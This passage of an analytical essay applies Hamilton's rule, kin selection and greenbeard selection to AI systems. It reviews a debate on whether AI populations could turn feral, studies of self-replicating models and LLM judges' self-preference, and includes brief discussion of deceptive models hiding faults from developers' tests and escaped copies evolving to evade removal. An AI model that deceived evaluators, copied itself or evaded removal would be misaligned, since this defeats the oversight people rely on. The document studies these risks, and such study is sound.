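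Boudry and Friederich cite aviation against the claim that competition erodes safety. Airlines compete for passengers who want safe flights, and flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that regulators face a harder job with AI, which has far more uses than an aeroplane and more ways to go wrong. The aviation case also depends on crashes being obvious, because passengers would have put much less pressure on airlines if nobody could tell which flights were unsafe.

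The domestication reply is most convincing when applied to lineage goals. People may select AI systems for usefulness, charm or ruthlessness, but hardly anyone buys one because it helps related systems. If that trait spread under human choice, it would have to accompany another trait that people did want.

### Evolution in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) showed how one trait can accompany another. The researchers gave 20 AI agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, so the prompt was the replicator. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. In one market, they fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, they ignored mistakes and charged an agent 1 unit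 for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote.

When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no information about how the market worked, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that reworded the prompts had no information about the rules either, so neither it nor the agents could have been scheming to win.

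In the market with fines, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the market that charged for tokens, average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, even though wrong answers weren't rewarded. The model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, so prompts that told it to leave out the working reduced both the charges and the accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version with no payments, in which the program removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy there rose to 67%, so rewording alone doesn't explain the fall in the market that charged for tokens.

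Both sides of the dispute can use this result. The experimenters set the prices, so Boudry and Friederich could call it domestication. But the calculator that evolved gives wrong answers, which no customer would ask for. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a pair of traits they already knew to be linked, and warn that other links may be harder to anticipate. Real buyers would often notice bad arithmetic, but in many tasks nobody checks the results.

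A lineage can take over a whole population without its members helping one another. In 8 of the experiment's 10 runs with a charge for tokens, every agent at the end descended from a single founder, and on average the leading line made up 93% of the final population. When the program removed agents at random, the leading line averaged 32%, although both versions replaced about two agents per round. The agents never communicated or traded, so they had no way to help one another, but someone who saw only the family tree might conclude that the winning line had looked after its own members.

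### Breeders, ecosystems and open weights

The dispute reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. *Evolvable AI*, a paper by two biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), warns about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. This is nearly the distinction between domesticated and feral. The disagreement is about how close AI development has come to the ecosystem scenarios.

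Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, goes through the examples given by Müller and colleagues. One is Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, then parasites of the parasites, but only inside a sealed environment. Another is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see this as getting closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests, which largely determine whether an agent has offspring. He is right about who decides in this case. An agent in the archive could help a relative reproduce only by improving the relative's test scores.

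Müller and colleagues object that comparing AI to farm animals is falsely reassuring. According to a caption in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, animal breeders selected for traits, such as milk yield, that had no effect on people's ability to control the animals' reproduction, whereas AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which may erode human control.

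Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. He thinks a drive to escape has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. This addresses motive, but the objection is partly about ability. A chess program can only play chess, whereas an agent that can manage servers and write software has much of what it would need to copy itself. It could do so without wanting to, because of a badly worded instruction or because it was acting out a story about a rogue AI.

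Anyone can download, alter and pass on an open-weights model. Boudry quotes the objection that with so many users, hobbyists and competitors doing the selecting, the situation looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". He replies that selection by many people is still breeding, since thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds without a central plan. He adds that varied tastes should pull AI models in different directions, as they did with dogs, and make it less likely that all of them become selfish.

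The reply works if tastes vary. If most people prefer systems that keep them talking, thousands of independent choosers will select for the same trait. A crowd of breeders also cannot withdraw a trait. A company can replace a faulty model everywhere if it runs only on the company's own servers, but not if people have already downloaded the files.

Müller and colleagues also argue that later selection can undo earlier selection. A company may train a model to be docile, but a platform may then select for engagement and criminals for skill at attack. Boudry agrees that this happens but blames the people involved, as we blame tobacco companies for addictive cigarettes. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to make a stronger drug. Boudry thinks this only redescribes what happened and adds nothing, like the talk of scheming spaniel genes.

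The redescription is sometimes informative. Boudry and Friederich write that it can be very useful to think of songs, rituals and superstitions as selfish replicators while people copy them without much reflection, but that this way of thinking loses its value once people start to direct their traditions consciously. Some copying of AI systems could be equally unreflective. For example, a companion persona might persuade lonely users to post its prompt on other websites. People would make every copy by hand, as they do with chain letters, but the persona's effect on its readers would explain its spread better than any plan of theirs. A trait that promotes copies of itself could therefore spread before any system is able to copy itself.

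### What a breeder can see

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even full human control over copying can fail. As AI systems become more complex, people won't understand what produces the systems' behaviour and will have to judge them by the behaviour itself. Tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic once in 100,000 tasks on average, developers who test it on 10,000 tasks have about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. Customers who then give it a million tasks should expect about ten such failures.

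Boudry accepts this but points out that it was true of all breeding until recently, since breeders chose dogs by looks and temperament without knowing what a gene was. The comparison leaves out the difference in scale. A developer who overlooks a dangerous tendency in a model may release it to millions of people at once, far more than one litter of dogs could affect.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues believe that deceptive AI systems could gain leverage over people and use it to expand their abilities, including the ability to replicate. Boudry replies that a moth's deception benefits its own genes, whereas deceiving people has no effect on whether a deployed model is copied in future. That claim is too strong, because developers decide what to release partly by testing for bad behaviour. A model that hid its faults would be more likely to pass, and a chatbot that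 flattered its customers might sell better.

Boudry's stronger point is that AI companies train against deception, which makes it a disadvantage. But this applies only to deception they detect. Boudry and Friederich had considered a selfish model that understands how people are selecting it and hides its motives. They noted that this scenario starts with a model that is already selfish, so it can't explain where the selfishness came from. They added that a Darwinian version would need many generations of models, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever reacting effectively. Nobody in the exchange describes such a case.

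### Systems that copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that reproduce without human control would be a grave danger if they became superintelligent. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, though he thinks a release will probably happen eventually, by accident or through malice.

Müller and colleagues cite two studies on whether current AI systems can copy themselves. In one, AI systems did so without explicit instructions. In the other, language models broke into other computers and made unauthorised copies of themselves on them. Müller and colleagues say this ability is not yet a result of evolution, but that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. Neither side points to any population of AI systems sustaining itself in the outside world.

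A system that can copy itself once may still be far from founding a population. Each copy needs a computer to run on, and must on average make at least one more successful copy before someone removes it. If 100 escaped copies produce 80 successful new ones, those produce 64, and the decline continues at that rate, the line will die out after about 500 copies in total. If each copy averages slightly more than one, the line can keep growing until it runs short of computers. A single demonstration of self-copying provides very little evidence about this average, which depends on the defenders as much as on the model.

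Since exact copying produces no new variants, an escaped population would evolve only if something changed the systems, for example if they retrained or rewrote themselves. Attempts to remove them would then act as selection. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which kill the vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry agrees that incomplete removal would favour systems better at evading it, but he expects a long arms race that neither side finally wins, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

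Computer viruses may be too easy a case to compare with AI systems that can evolve. Boudry and Friederich themselves class most viruses as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, because they copy themselves without mutating. People write nearly all the improvements. The fact that we have survived decades of trouble from viruses is therefore weak evidence about how we would fare against evolving programs.

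An escaped AI model would start out with the dispositions its developers gave it, and selection would need time and variation to change them. Similarly, one reader of Boudry's essay commented that feral dogs, though they breed on their own, are still more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that humans bred.

Even if AI systems escaped human control, selection among them might not be blind. Boudry and Friederich suggest that a capable AI system could plan its own successors and so become a breeder. Its goals would then determine which systems it copied. If it favoured its relatives, that favouritism would be causing the selection rather than resulting from it, and would probably have come from the system's training.

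### Questions to ask about a claim of selection

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say regulators cannot act on it without measurable thresholds. They want risk assessments to examine both the model and the whole system of agents around it. Until such thresholds exist, a reader can use a few questions to test a claim that "selection will favour" some trait in AI systems.

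1. Does anything get copied? If the claim is about training, the trait spreads because a grader rewards it, and we should ask what the grader rewards.
2. Who makes the copies, and could they stop? A company can withdraw a model from its own servers. Nobody can withdraw a file that thousands of people have downloaded.
3. What can the choosers observe? They can select against a fault only if they notice it, and they may favour a bad trait because it comes with a good one.
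4. Would the trait spread just as well if it benefited strangers? If so, as with the coding agent's helpful notes, the explanation is usefulness and kinship adds nothing.
5. What would have happened with random copying? Some lineages die out by chance, so one line's success needs a comparison like the one that Pilgrim and colleagues made.
6. Would the copying continue if people stopped doing it? For a feral population, the answer is yes.

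## Measuring relatedness between copies, variants and successors

Relatedness, the *r* in Hamilton's rule, compares the recipient with the average competitor, so it depends on who else is in the population as well as on how alike the two individuals are. Two instances of an AI model run on identical weights, as clones share identical genes, but that alone does not make *r* equal to 1. If it did, selection would favour any help between them that benefited the recipient more than it harmed the helper.

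### A difference between two chances

Biologists calculate relatedness as a regression coefficient, the slope of the line that best predicts a partner's trait from the actor's own. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule*, write it as

*r = Cov(p′, p) / Var(p)*

Here *p* is 1 if the actor carries the gene and 0 if it doesn't, and *p′* is the same for its partner. The covariance measures how much *p* and *p′* vary together, and the variance measures how much *p* varies among actors.

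With only two types, the formula reduces to a subtraction, which van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton’s rule be violated?*, gives as

*r = P(C|C) − P(C|D)*

Cooperators (C) carry the helping trait, and defectors (D) lack it. To measure relatedness, we take the chance that a cooperator's partner is also a cooperator and subtract the chance that a defector's partner is a cooperator.

The sibling calculation at the start could skip the subtraction because it concerned a rare gene, which siblings of non-carriers hardly ever carry. For a common gene, the amount to subtract is large. In Okasha and Martens's model, it is as if a fraction *r* of actors always got a partner of their own type and the rest drew one at random from the whole population. If 90% of the population carries the gene and *r* is 0.5, a carrier's partner carries it 95% of the time and a non-carrier's partner 45% of the time. If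 everyone drew partners at random, both figures would be 90% and relatedness would be zero, even though carriers would still help other carriers 90% of the time.

Family trees matter to relatedness only because shared ancestry makes genes match. CSHL Press' *Hamilton's Rule*, an online note to an evolution textbook, starts from the chance that a gene picked from one individual and a gene picked from another descend from the same ancestral copy. For full siblings whose parents are unrelated, that chance is 1/4. Without inbreeding, relatedness is twice that chance, so full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2.

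### A hundred deployment slots

Suppose a company has 100 deployment slots, each running one AI system. Fifty run systems from lineage A, which help others, and the rest run systems from lineage B, which don't. Each system has a partner whose work it could help. Helping reduces the helper's future copies by one and increases the partner's by three. For now, we ignore that extra copies would compete for the same slots.

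| How the company pairs systems | Chance that an A's partner is an A | Chance that a B's partner is an A | *r* | Average gain to an A | Average gain to a B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always within a lineage | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Within a lineage 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| At random | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In every row, A's lead over B equals *rb* − *c*. It is 2 copies when help stays in the lineage, half a copy at 75%, and −1 when the company pairs systems at random. In the random case the A systems still gain from one another's help, but the B systems gain just as much and pay nothing. (Strictly, *r* is then very slightly negative. An A can't be its own partner, so only 49 of its 99 possible partners are A, against 50 of 99 for a B.)

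Now suppose A takes over all 100 slots. With no B systems left, the second chance in the subtraction can't be calculated, and the variance in the regression formula is zero, so *r* is undefined. Every system gains two copies, A's share stays at 100%, and there is no variation for selection to act on. Identical weights alone therefore don't make *r* equal to 1.

Relatedness becomes defined again as soon as a variant appears. Suppose fine-tuning turns one of 100 identical systems into a variant that accepts help but gives none. Under random pairing, its partner is certain to be a helper, so it gains three copies while the others gain about two. Helping then starts to decline, even though 99 of the 100 systems have the same weights. To prevent this, the variant's copies would have to be paired mostly with one another as they spread. This often happens in clonal animals, because daughters live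 near their mothers. It doesn't happen under a scheduler that sends each job to whichever machine is free.

If a company runs a million copies of one model, nearly all the help among its agents will go to copies of that model, but that share alone doesn't measure relatedness. We would also need to know which agents receive help from, or work alongside, the systems that lack the trait.

### Are AI systems one another's kin?

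In a short passage on kin selection, Hendrycks claims that it won't lead AI systems to be kind to people, because we are too different from them for our survival to spread their information. He points out that we are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and we wouldn't want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows. He also claims that kin selection will tend to make AI systems favour one another, since "AIs will have far more kinship with one another than with us".

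The passage prints Hamilton's inequality backwards, with the cost-benefit ratio greater than relatedness. Kin selection requires the ratio to be smaller (*c/b* < *r*). Relatedness between a person and an AI system is about zero, so any costly help would pass the test as printed, and the passage would predict self-sacrificing AI systems. This is obviously a slip, and the claim about people follows once the inequality is corrected.

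For a nepotistic trait to spread among AI systems, the systems that have it must leave more copies than the AI systems that lack it. How much both differ from humans does not affect which leave more copies. A system that helped every other AI system would help those without the trait as much as those with it, as in the bottom row of the table. The claim that AI systems will favour one another therefore does not follow, because it compares them with humans instead of with other AI systems.

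Dawkins corrected the same inference about people in *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection* (1979). The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn had objected that even supposedly unrelated humans share more than 99% of their genes, so kin selection should make them altruistic towards everybody. Dawkins asked what would happen if universal altruists competed with altruists who helped only close kin. A rare kin altruist among universal altruists receives help from everyone and gives its own help mostly to other kin altruists, so its type spreads. If universal altruists are the rare type, they give most of their help to kin altruists and decline. Because both types carry the shared 99% of genes, those genes don't affect which type spreads.

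If kin selection did act on AI systems, we should expect them to favour close relatives rather than AI systems in general. Copies of one company's model might favour each other over a rival company's model, and perhaps over heavily modified versions of themselves. That could still be bad for people, but it is a different danger from all AI systems acting together. Hendrycks gives a separate reason to expect AI systems to act together, which is that groups made up only of AI systems would outcompete groups that include humans. This argument relies on competition between groups and doesn't require kinship.

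### Variants and successors

Relatedness always concerns a particular trait, so how much two weights files differ is a poor guide to it. Fine-tuning on legal documents may change every weight, but if the tuned model still helps the systems the original helped, relatedness at the helping trait stays the same. In the 100-slot example, half of A's slots could run the legal version and *r* would still be 1, provided both versions helped only members of the family.

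A very small change can matter more. Suppose that developers train the helping habit out of 10 of A's 50 systems, perhaps by altering only a few of the weights. The other 40 still help any member of the family, because they can't tell which ones were modified. A helper's partner is now a helper 39 times out of 49, or about 80%. Among the 60 systems that don't help, the 10 modified ones are paired with helpers about 82% of the time and the 50 in lineage B never are, which averages to about 14%. Relatedness is therefore about 0.66.

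With the same costs and benefits as before, helping still spreads relative to not helping, but the modified systems do best. They gain about 2.4 copies each, the helpers about 1.4 and lineage B none. If this continued until B disappeared, the population would consist of helpers and modified systems that receive help without giving it. They would be partnered at random and relatedness would have fallen to about zero, so a lineage can outcompete its rivals through mutual help and then stop helping.

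A successor trained from scratch may still learn the helping trait from its training data, and one that keeps its predecessor's name and manner may lack it. Comparing the files would not show whether either one has the trait. To measure relatedness, someone would have to find out which systems have it and then whose work benefits from their help.

### Greenbeards and kind selection

Since only the trait counts, helpers could in principle ignore ancestry and look for the trait directly. Hamilton raised this possibility in 1964, and Dawkins later illustrated it with an imaginary gene that gave its bearers a green beard and made them kind to anyone else who had one. Biologists now call such genes greenbeards. *Expanded Social Fitness and Hamilton's Rule for Kin, Kith, and Kind* (Queller, 2011) explains that a greenbeard gene has to produce a cue, detect the cue in others, and direct some special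 treatment at those who show it.

Greenbeards were long mostly a thought experiment, but biologists have since found real ones. Some fire ant workers identify and attack queens that lack the workers' version of a gene. Other greenbeards work without identifying anyone. Many bacteria carry a cluster of genes for making both a poison and its antidote. Under stress, some of the cells release the poison into their surroundings, killing only the neighbours that lack the cluster.

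Queller groups greenbeards under "kind selection", in which an actor's behaviour affects others differently according to whether they share the trait. He separates it from kin selection, where ancestry does the work and the relative need not show the trait at all, as with a queen bee that her workers feed. The regression formula covers both, as Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, points out, because it registers a match between partners whatever produced it. Queller thinks that lumping them together hides what is going on, and he expands Hamilton's rule to

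*−c + rb + sd + fm > 0*

The first two terms are nearly the usual ones. In the third, *d* is an extra benefit that arises only when both partners have the trait. For a trait that individuals either have or lack, *s* is the chance that a carrier's partner also carries it. We don't need to subtract anything this time, because non-carriers never get *d*.

AI systems could do something like this without recognising one another. Suppose A's systems write their notes in a shorthand that only A's systems can read. With random pairing and 50 slots each, each A system gains half a copy on average and each B system gains nothing, so the shorthand spreads even though ordinary relatedness is about zero. If A holds only 10 slots, nine notes in ten are wasted and each A system loses about 0.7 of a copy. At these costs and benefits, the shorthand benefits A only when A already has more than about a third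 of the slots. Kind selection often depends in this way on how common the trait is, but the basic form of Hamilton's rule does not.

The last term, *fm*, covers what Queller calls kith selection, which requires neither shared ancestry nor a shared trait. The actor affects its partner, and some of the effect comes back to the actor. In a lichen, an alga that supplies more carbon may get more nitrogen from its fungal partner. An AI model that gets copied because it serves its customers well benefits in a similar way. Hendrycks's statement that preserving humans would not help AI systems spread their information is right about kinship, but it leaves out this return benefit, which lasts as long as people do the copying.

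Queller expects greenbeards to produce only simple kinds of cooperation. Close relatives match across the whole genome, which lets many genes evolve to extend the cooperation between them. Two greenbeards may match at only one gene, in which case their other genes gain nothing from cooperating. Exact copies of an AI model are like close relatives because they match in every trait that the weights determine. Two unrelated models that merely write in the same style are more like greenbeards.

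### Can models recognise their own text?

Writing style is an obvious candidate for a language model's green beard, but the evidence that models can recognise their own style is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the early studies. Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to tell their own text from that of people and other models, and that this ability was associated with a preference for their own text. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent recognition. The models picked the answer they rated best, regardless of its source.

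*Know Thyself?* (2025) reported worse results. It tested whether models could tell if a given text was their own. A model could score 90% by always answering no, but most scored lower. When they had to name the exact model that had written a text, they did about as well as guessing, which would be right 10% of the time.

A more recent experiment found that some models clearly recognised text as their own, depending on where it appeared in a conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, presented the same text as the model's own message, a user's message or a system instruction, and asked 25 open-weight models who had written it. Seven recognised the messages presented as their own. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the text was in the model's own slot and at most 0.07 when it was elsewhere.

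The models in this experiment identified text as their own based on the conversation's formatting, whether or not they had written it. Li and colleagues traced the effect to a mark in the models' internal activity that distinguishes text in the assistant's role. When they removed the mark from a model's message, the model stopped identifying the message as its own, and when they added it to a user's message, the model became more likely to identify that message as its own. This resembles a bird feeding whatever chick is in its nest. The rule usually works because text in the assistant's slot usually does come from the model, but a rival model's text in the same slot would also pass as the model's own.

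### Do models favour their own text?

A model used as a judge will favour related models, even without recognising them, if it gives higher scores to a style they share. This matters in practice because developers often use models to grade other models' output.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 real questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question with their authorship hidden. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

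Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 of a place. If the judges favoured their own names, the bias should have grown. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that, in some settings, judges are swayed by labels that present an answer as their own or as another model's. A label would still make a poor green beard, since anyone can attach one.

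Models also favour answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four somewhat older families judge pairs of answers, with no model judging its own. They took one family's answers at a time and measured whether the judge from that family supported them more than the other judges did. All four families showed a bias, of between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. A more obvious measure, comparing how often a judge prefers its own family with how often it prefers the others, made the Qwen judge look very biased and the Yi judge look fair, but mostly because Qwen's answers were good and Yi's were weak. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that process images, where nine of 12 pairings among Qwen-based models showed favouritism.

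Familiarity explains much of this. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. Judges gave tokens in their own family's answers roughly twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. Adding predictability to the statistical model reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%. The researchers don't claim that predictability causes the preference, but a judge that preferred familiar prose would produce most of the pattern without recognising its relatives.

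Some of the older evidence for self-preference may be an artefact. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) looked at questions the judge had got wrong and compared its votes for its own wrong answers with those for other models' wrong answers. A judge that can't tell which answer is right will often vote for a wrong one, whoever wrote it. In repeats of four well-known studies, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance. Ansari and colleagues' comparison deals with differences in quality but leaves a related problem. A model with a mistaken view about a drug will put it in its answer and then approve of it as a judge, even if it doesn't recognise the answer as its own.

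For such a preference to work like a greenbeard, high marks would have to lead to more copies, and they plausibly do. Ansari and colleagues cite a review which found that OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarking, and a hospital that relied on one of those benchmarks might buy a close relative of the judge. Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of judges changed 18.5% of the results compared with a balanced panel. But all eight models that Ansari and colleagues tested had the bias, so there was no unbiased type for the biased models to outcompete. The advantage goes to whichever family people appoint as the judge. Selection would strengthen the bias only if judges with a stronger bias won more copies for their relatives, and those relatives also had a stronger bias.

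### Relatedness written in by a designer

In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) built Hamilton's rule into artificial agents. They gave each agent a string of artificial genes and defined relatedness as the share of positions at which two strings match. The strings 1111 and 1110 match at three of four positions, so their relatedness is 0.75. The researchers then rewarded each agent with its own payoff plus its partner's payoff multiplied by their relatedness.

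In one experiment, 64 agents, one for every possible string of six genes with two variants each, learned by trial and error to play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, but both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them exceeded *c/b*, as Hamilton's rule would suggest, where *c* is the payoff an agent gives up by cooperating and *b* is the payoff its opponent gains. When the agents received only their own payoffs, they all refused to cooperate.

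This similarity score is the share of genes in common, which Dawkins warned against using. Two agents picked at random from the 64 match at about half their positions, so the formula gives strangers a relatedness of about 0.5. If cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.5, the agents will cooperate with an average stranger. When relatedness is measured relative to the population average, an average stranger's relatedness is about zero, and an opponent that matches at five positions out of six has a relatedness of about 0.67, not 0.83. The artificial genes influence play only through the reward. They don't encode a strategy, and the agents in these experiments don't reproduce, so no strategy spreads by inheritance.

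Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, adapted Hamilton's rule to decide when one robot should give way to another. They replaced reproductive success with progress on a task, and defined relatedness as the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of one's own. If one task is four times as important as the other, relatedness is 4 in one direction and 1/4 in the other, whereas relatedness between siblings is the same in both directions and never exceeds 1. In a simulation where two robots had to swap places, the one with the less important task backed up and took the longer way round. Butler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems*, applied the same approach to safety. A robot's importance rose as it approached its safety limit, so relatedness could change from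 one moment to the next.

These designs may well be useful, but their designers wrote concern for others into the rewards or constraints, so the agents' cooperation is not evidence that selection would produce it. The designs do show that a developer could deliberately build in concern for related systems, without evolution. To test selection, researchers would have to start with agents rewarded only for their own success, copy the successful ones with small changes, and see whether helping spreads when *rb* exceeds *c*.

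## Weighing costs, benefits and competition among copies

Besides relatedness, Hamilton's rule includes a benefit, *b*, and a cost, *c*. With AI systems, it is easy to measure both *b* and *c* in the wrong units, and a gain for one copy may be a loss for another. The rule's derivation shows what *b* and *c* have to mean.

### From the Price equation to Hamilton's rule

In 1970, George Price published an equation for how the average of a heritable trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that individuals either have (*p* = 1) or lack (*p* = 0), it is

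*w̄Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)*

Here *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Δ*p̄* is the change in the share of the population that has the trait. The covariance is positive if individuals with the trait leave more copies than those without it, so it measures selection. The last term measures transmission, meaning any change between parents and offspring, such as mutation in animals or retraining in AI models.

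Changes during transmission can outweigh the effect of selection. In the earlier retraining example, selection raised a disposition's share by about 1.6 percentage points, but retraining lowered it by about 10.8. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the equation for a population of AI programs and finds that average fitness is sure to rise only if mutation rates are very low.

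Hamilton's rule follows in three steps, which Okasha and Martens set out in a more general form.

1. Assume that copying is faithful, so the transmission term is zero.
2. Assume that everyone starts with the same expected number of copies, *w₀*, loses *c* by helping, and gains *b* if its partner helps. Then *w* = *w₀* − *cp* + *bp′*, plus or minus chance, where *p′* is the partner's value of *p*.
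3. Put this expression for *w* into the covariance. The baseline is the same for everyone and chance is unrelated to the trait, so both drop out. What remains is −*c*Var(*p*) + *b*Cov(*p′*, *p*).

Since *r* is Cov(*p′*, *p*) divided by Var(*p*), the result is

*w̄Δp̄ = (rb − c)Var(p)*

As long as some individuals have the trait and others lack it, the variance is positive, so the trait's share rises exactly when *rb* > *c*.

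We can check this against the 100 deployment slots in the case where the company pairs systems within their lineage 75% of the time. Suppose each system would leave one copy without any help. The A systems then leave 2.25 copies each and the B systems 1.75, for an average of 2, and A's share rises from 50% to 56.25%. The left side of the equation is 2 × 0.0625, or 0.125. On the right, *rb* − *c* is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, so their product is also 0.125.

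Nearly everything that can be disputed about the rule comes from the assumption about *w*, which requires that *b* and *c* are numbers of copies, are the same for every pair, and add up without affecting each other.

### Counting copies instead of rewards

Biologists measure costs and benefits in units of reproductive fitness (Birch and Okasha 2015). For an AI system, *c* is therefore the number of further copies the helper can expect to lose by helping, and *b* is the number the recipient can expect to gain. Any analogue of Hamilton's rule, such as the one Lo and Zhao give for AI lineages, needs to define its units just as carefully.

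The benefit *b* and cost *c* in Hamilton's rule should be counted in copies, and task reward, the most tempting substitute, can give the wrong answer. Suppose two copies of a coding agent work for a customer who decides separately whether to renew each one. By helping, one agent lowers its own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 3. If *b* and *c* are measured in points and *r* = 1, the rule predicts that helping will spread. But suppose the lost point puts the helper below the customer's minimum score, so it loses a renewal that would have led to two further deployments on average. The recipient was already safely above the minimum, so its 3 points add only half a deployment on average. Measured in copies, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 2, so selection works against helping.

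Running time is an equally misleading measure of costs and benefits. When an instance stops early so that another copy can use its server, *c* is close to zero, because the instance would probably have left no further copies in its remaining hours. The other copy's extra hours count as a benefit only if they lead somebody to deploy more of the model. If they don't, *b* is zero too, and selection neither favours nor opposes stopping early.

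The same applies to comfort. If AI systems have feelings, one copy might spare another some distress by taking over a conversation with an abusive user. This could matter morally, but it would affect how common such behaviour becomes only if it changed what people copy.

Copies also differ in how many descendants they are likely to have. A checkpoint that developers use as the starting point for their next model may matter more to a trait's future than a million instances that answer questions and then stop running. Anyone who counts only the instances running next week could mistake an action that hinders a trait's spread for one that helps it, or vice versa.

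The costs and benefits of helping are hard to measure even in animals. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, says that nobody can directly measure such effects on expected offspring, because an organism's reproductive success depends on an unknowable variety of events. AI developers have the advantage that they can run the same situation many times with and without help, but they would still have to find out what customers and engineers deployed afterwards.

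A calculation in the right units can still count the same copies twice. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, give the example of a gene for helping full siblings. Because siblings tend to share the gene, a helper usually receives help too. If we credit the helper with both the ½*b* it gives and the ½*b* it receives, the net benefit is *b* − *c*, and helping seems to spread whenever *b* > *c*. The correct condition is ½*b* > *c*, because the help received is already credited to the siblings who gave it.

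For identical copies, the same mistake gives 2*b* − *c*. Suppose each copy gives up 3 future deployments to provide its partner with 2. Counting the benefit twice gives a net gain of 1 deployment per helper, but each act of help leaves the lineage with one fewer.

### When copies compete with one another

The 100-slot example did not account for where the extra copies would run. Suppose the number of slots is fixed, and a helper and its recipient are identical copies with *c* = 1 and *b* = 3. The helper gives up one slot, which goes to a rival lineage, and the recipient gains three. Whether their lineage gains overall depends on which systems had those three slots before.

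| Slots taken from rivals | Slots taken from the helper's own lineage | Net change for the helper's lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 + 3 − 2 = 0 |
| 0 | 3 | −1 + 3 − 3 = −1 |

The similarity between helper and recipient is the same in every row, and the recipient always gains three times what the helper loses. If we considered only these two facts, we would predict the same result each time.

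Biologists encountered this problem in animals that settle near their birthplace. These animals live among relatives they could help, but they also compete with those relatives. *Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor, 1992) works out how the two effects balance. In its model, *N* females breed on each patch. A helpful female loses *c* offspring, and her help adds *b* offspring, spread evenly over all the females on the patch, including herself. Some of the young leave for distant patches and the rest stay. The young on each patch then compete for its *N* breeding places.

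In the asexual version with four females per patch, a female's average relatedness to the young born on her patch is about 0.31 if half the young stay at home and about 0.64 if 90% stay. Without competition, helping would spread once *b* exceeded about 3.3*c* with half staying, or about 1.6*c* with 90% staying. But the extra young crowd out others born on the same patch, many of them also the helper's relatives. After subtracting those losses, Taylor found that *b* must exceed 4*c* however many stay. Since a helper receives a quarter of the benefit herself, this means helping spreads only if her own share exceeds her cost.

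Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011) argue in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited* that the two effects do not cancel exactly, even in a standard model of this kind. But high relatedness among neighbours is not enough to make helping spread.

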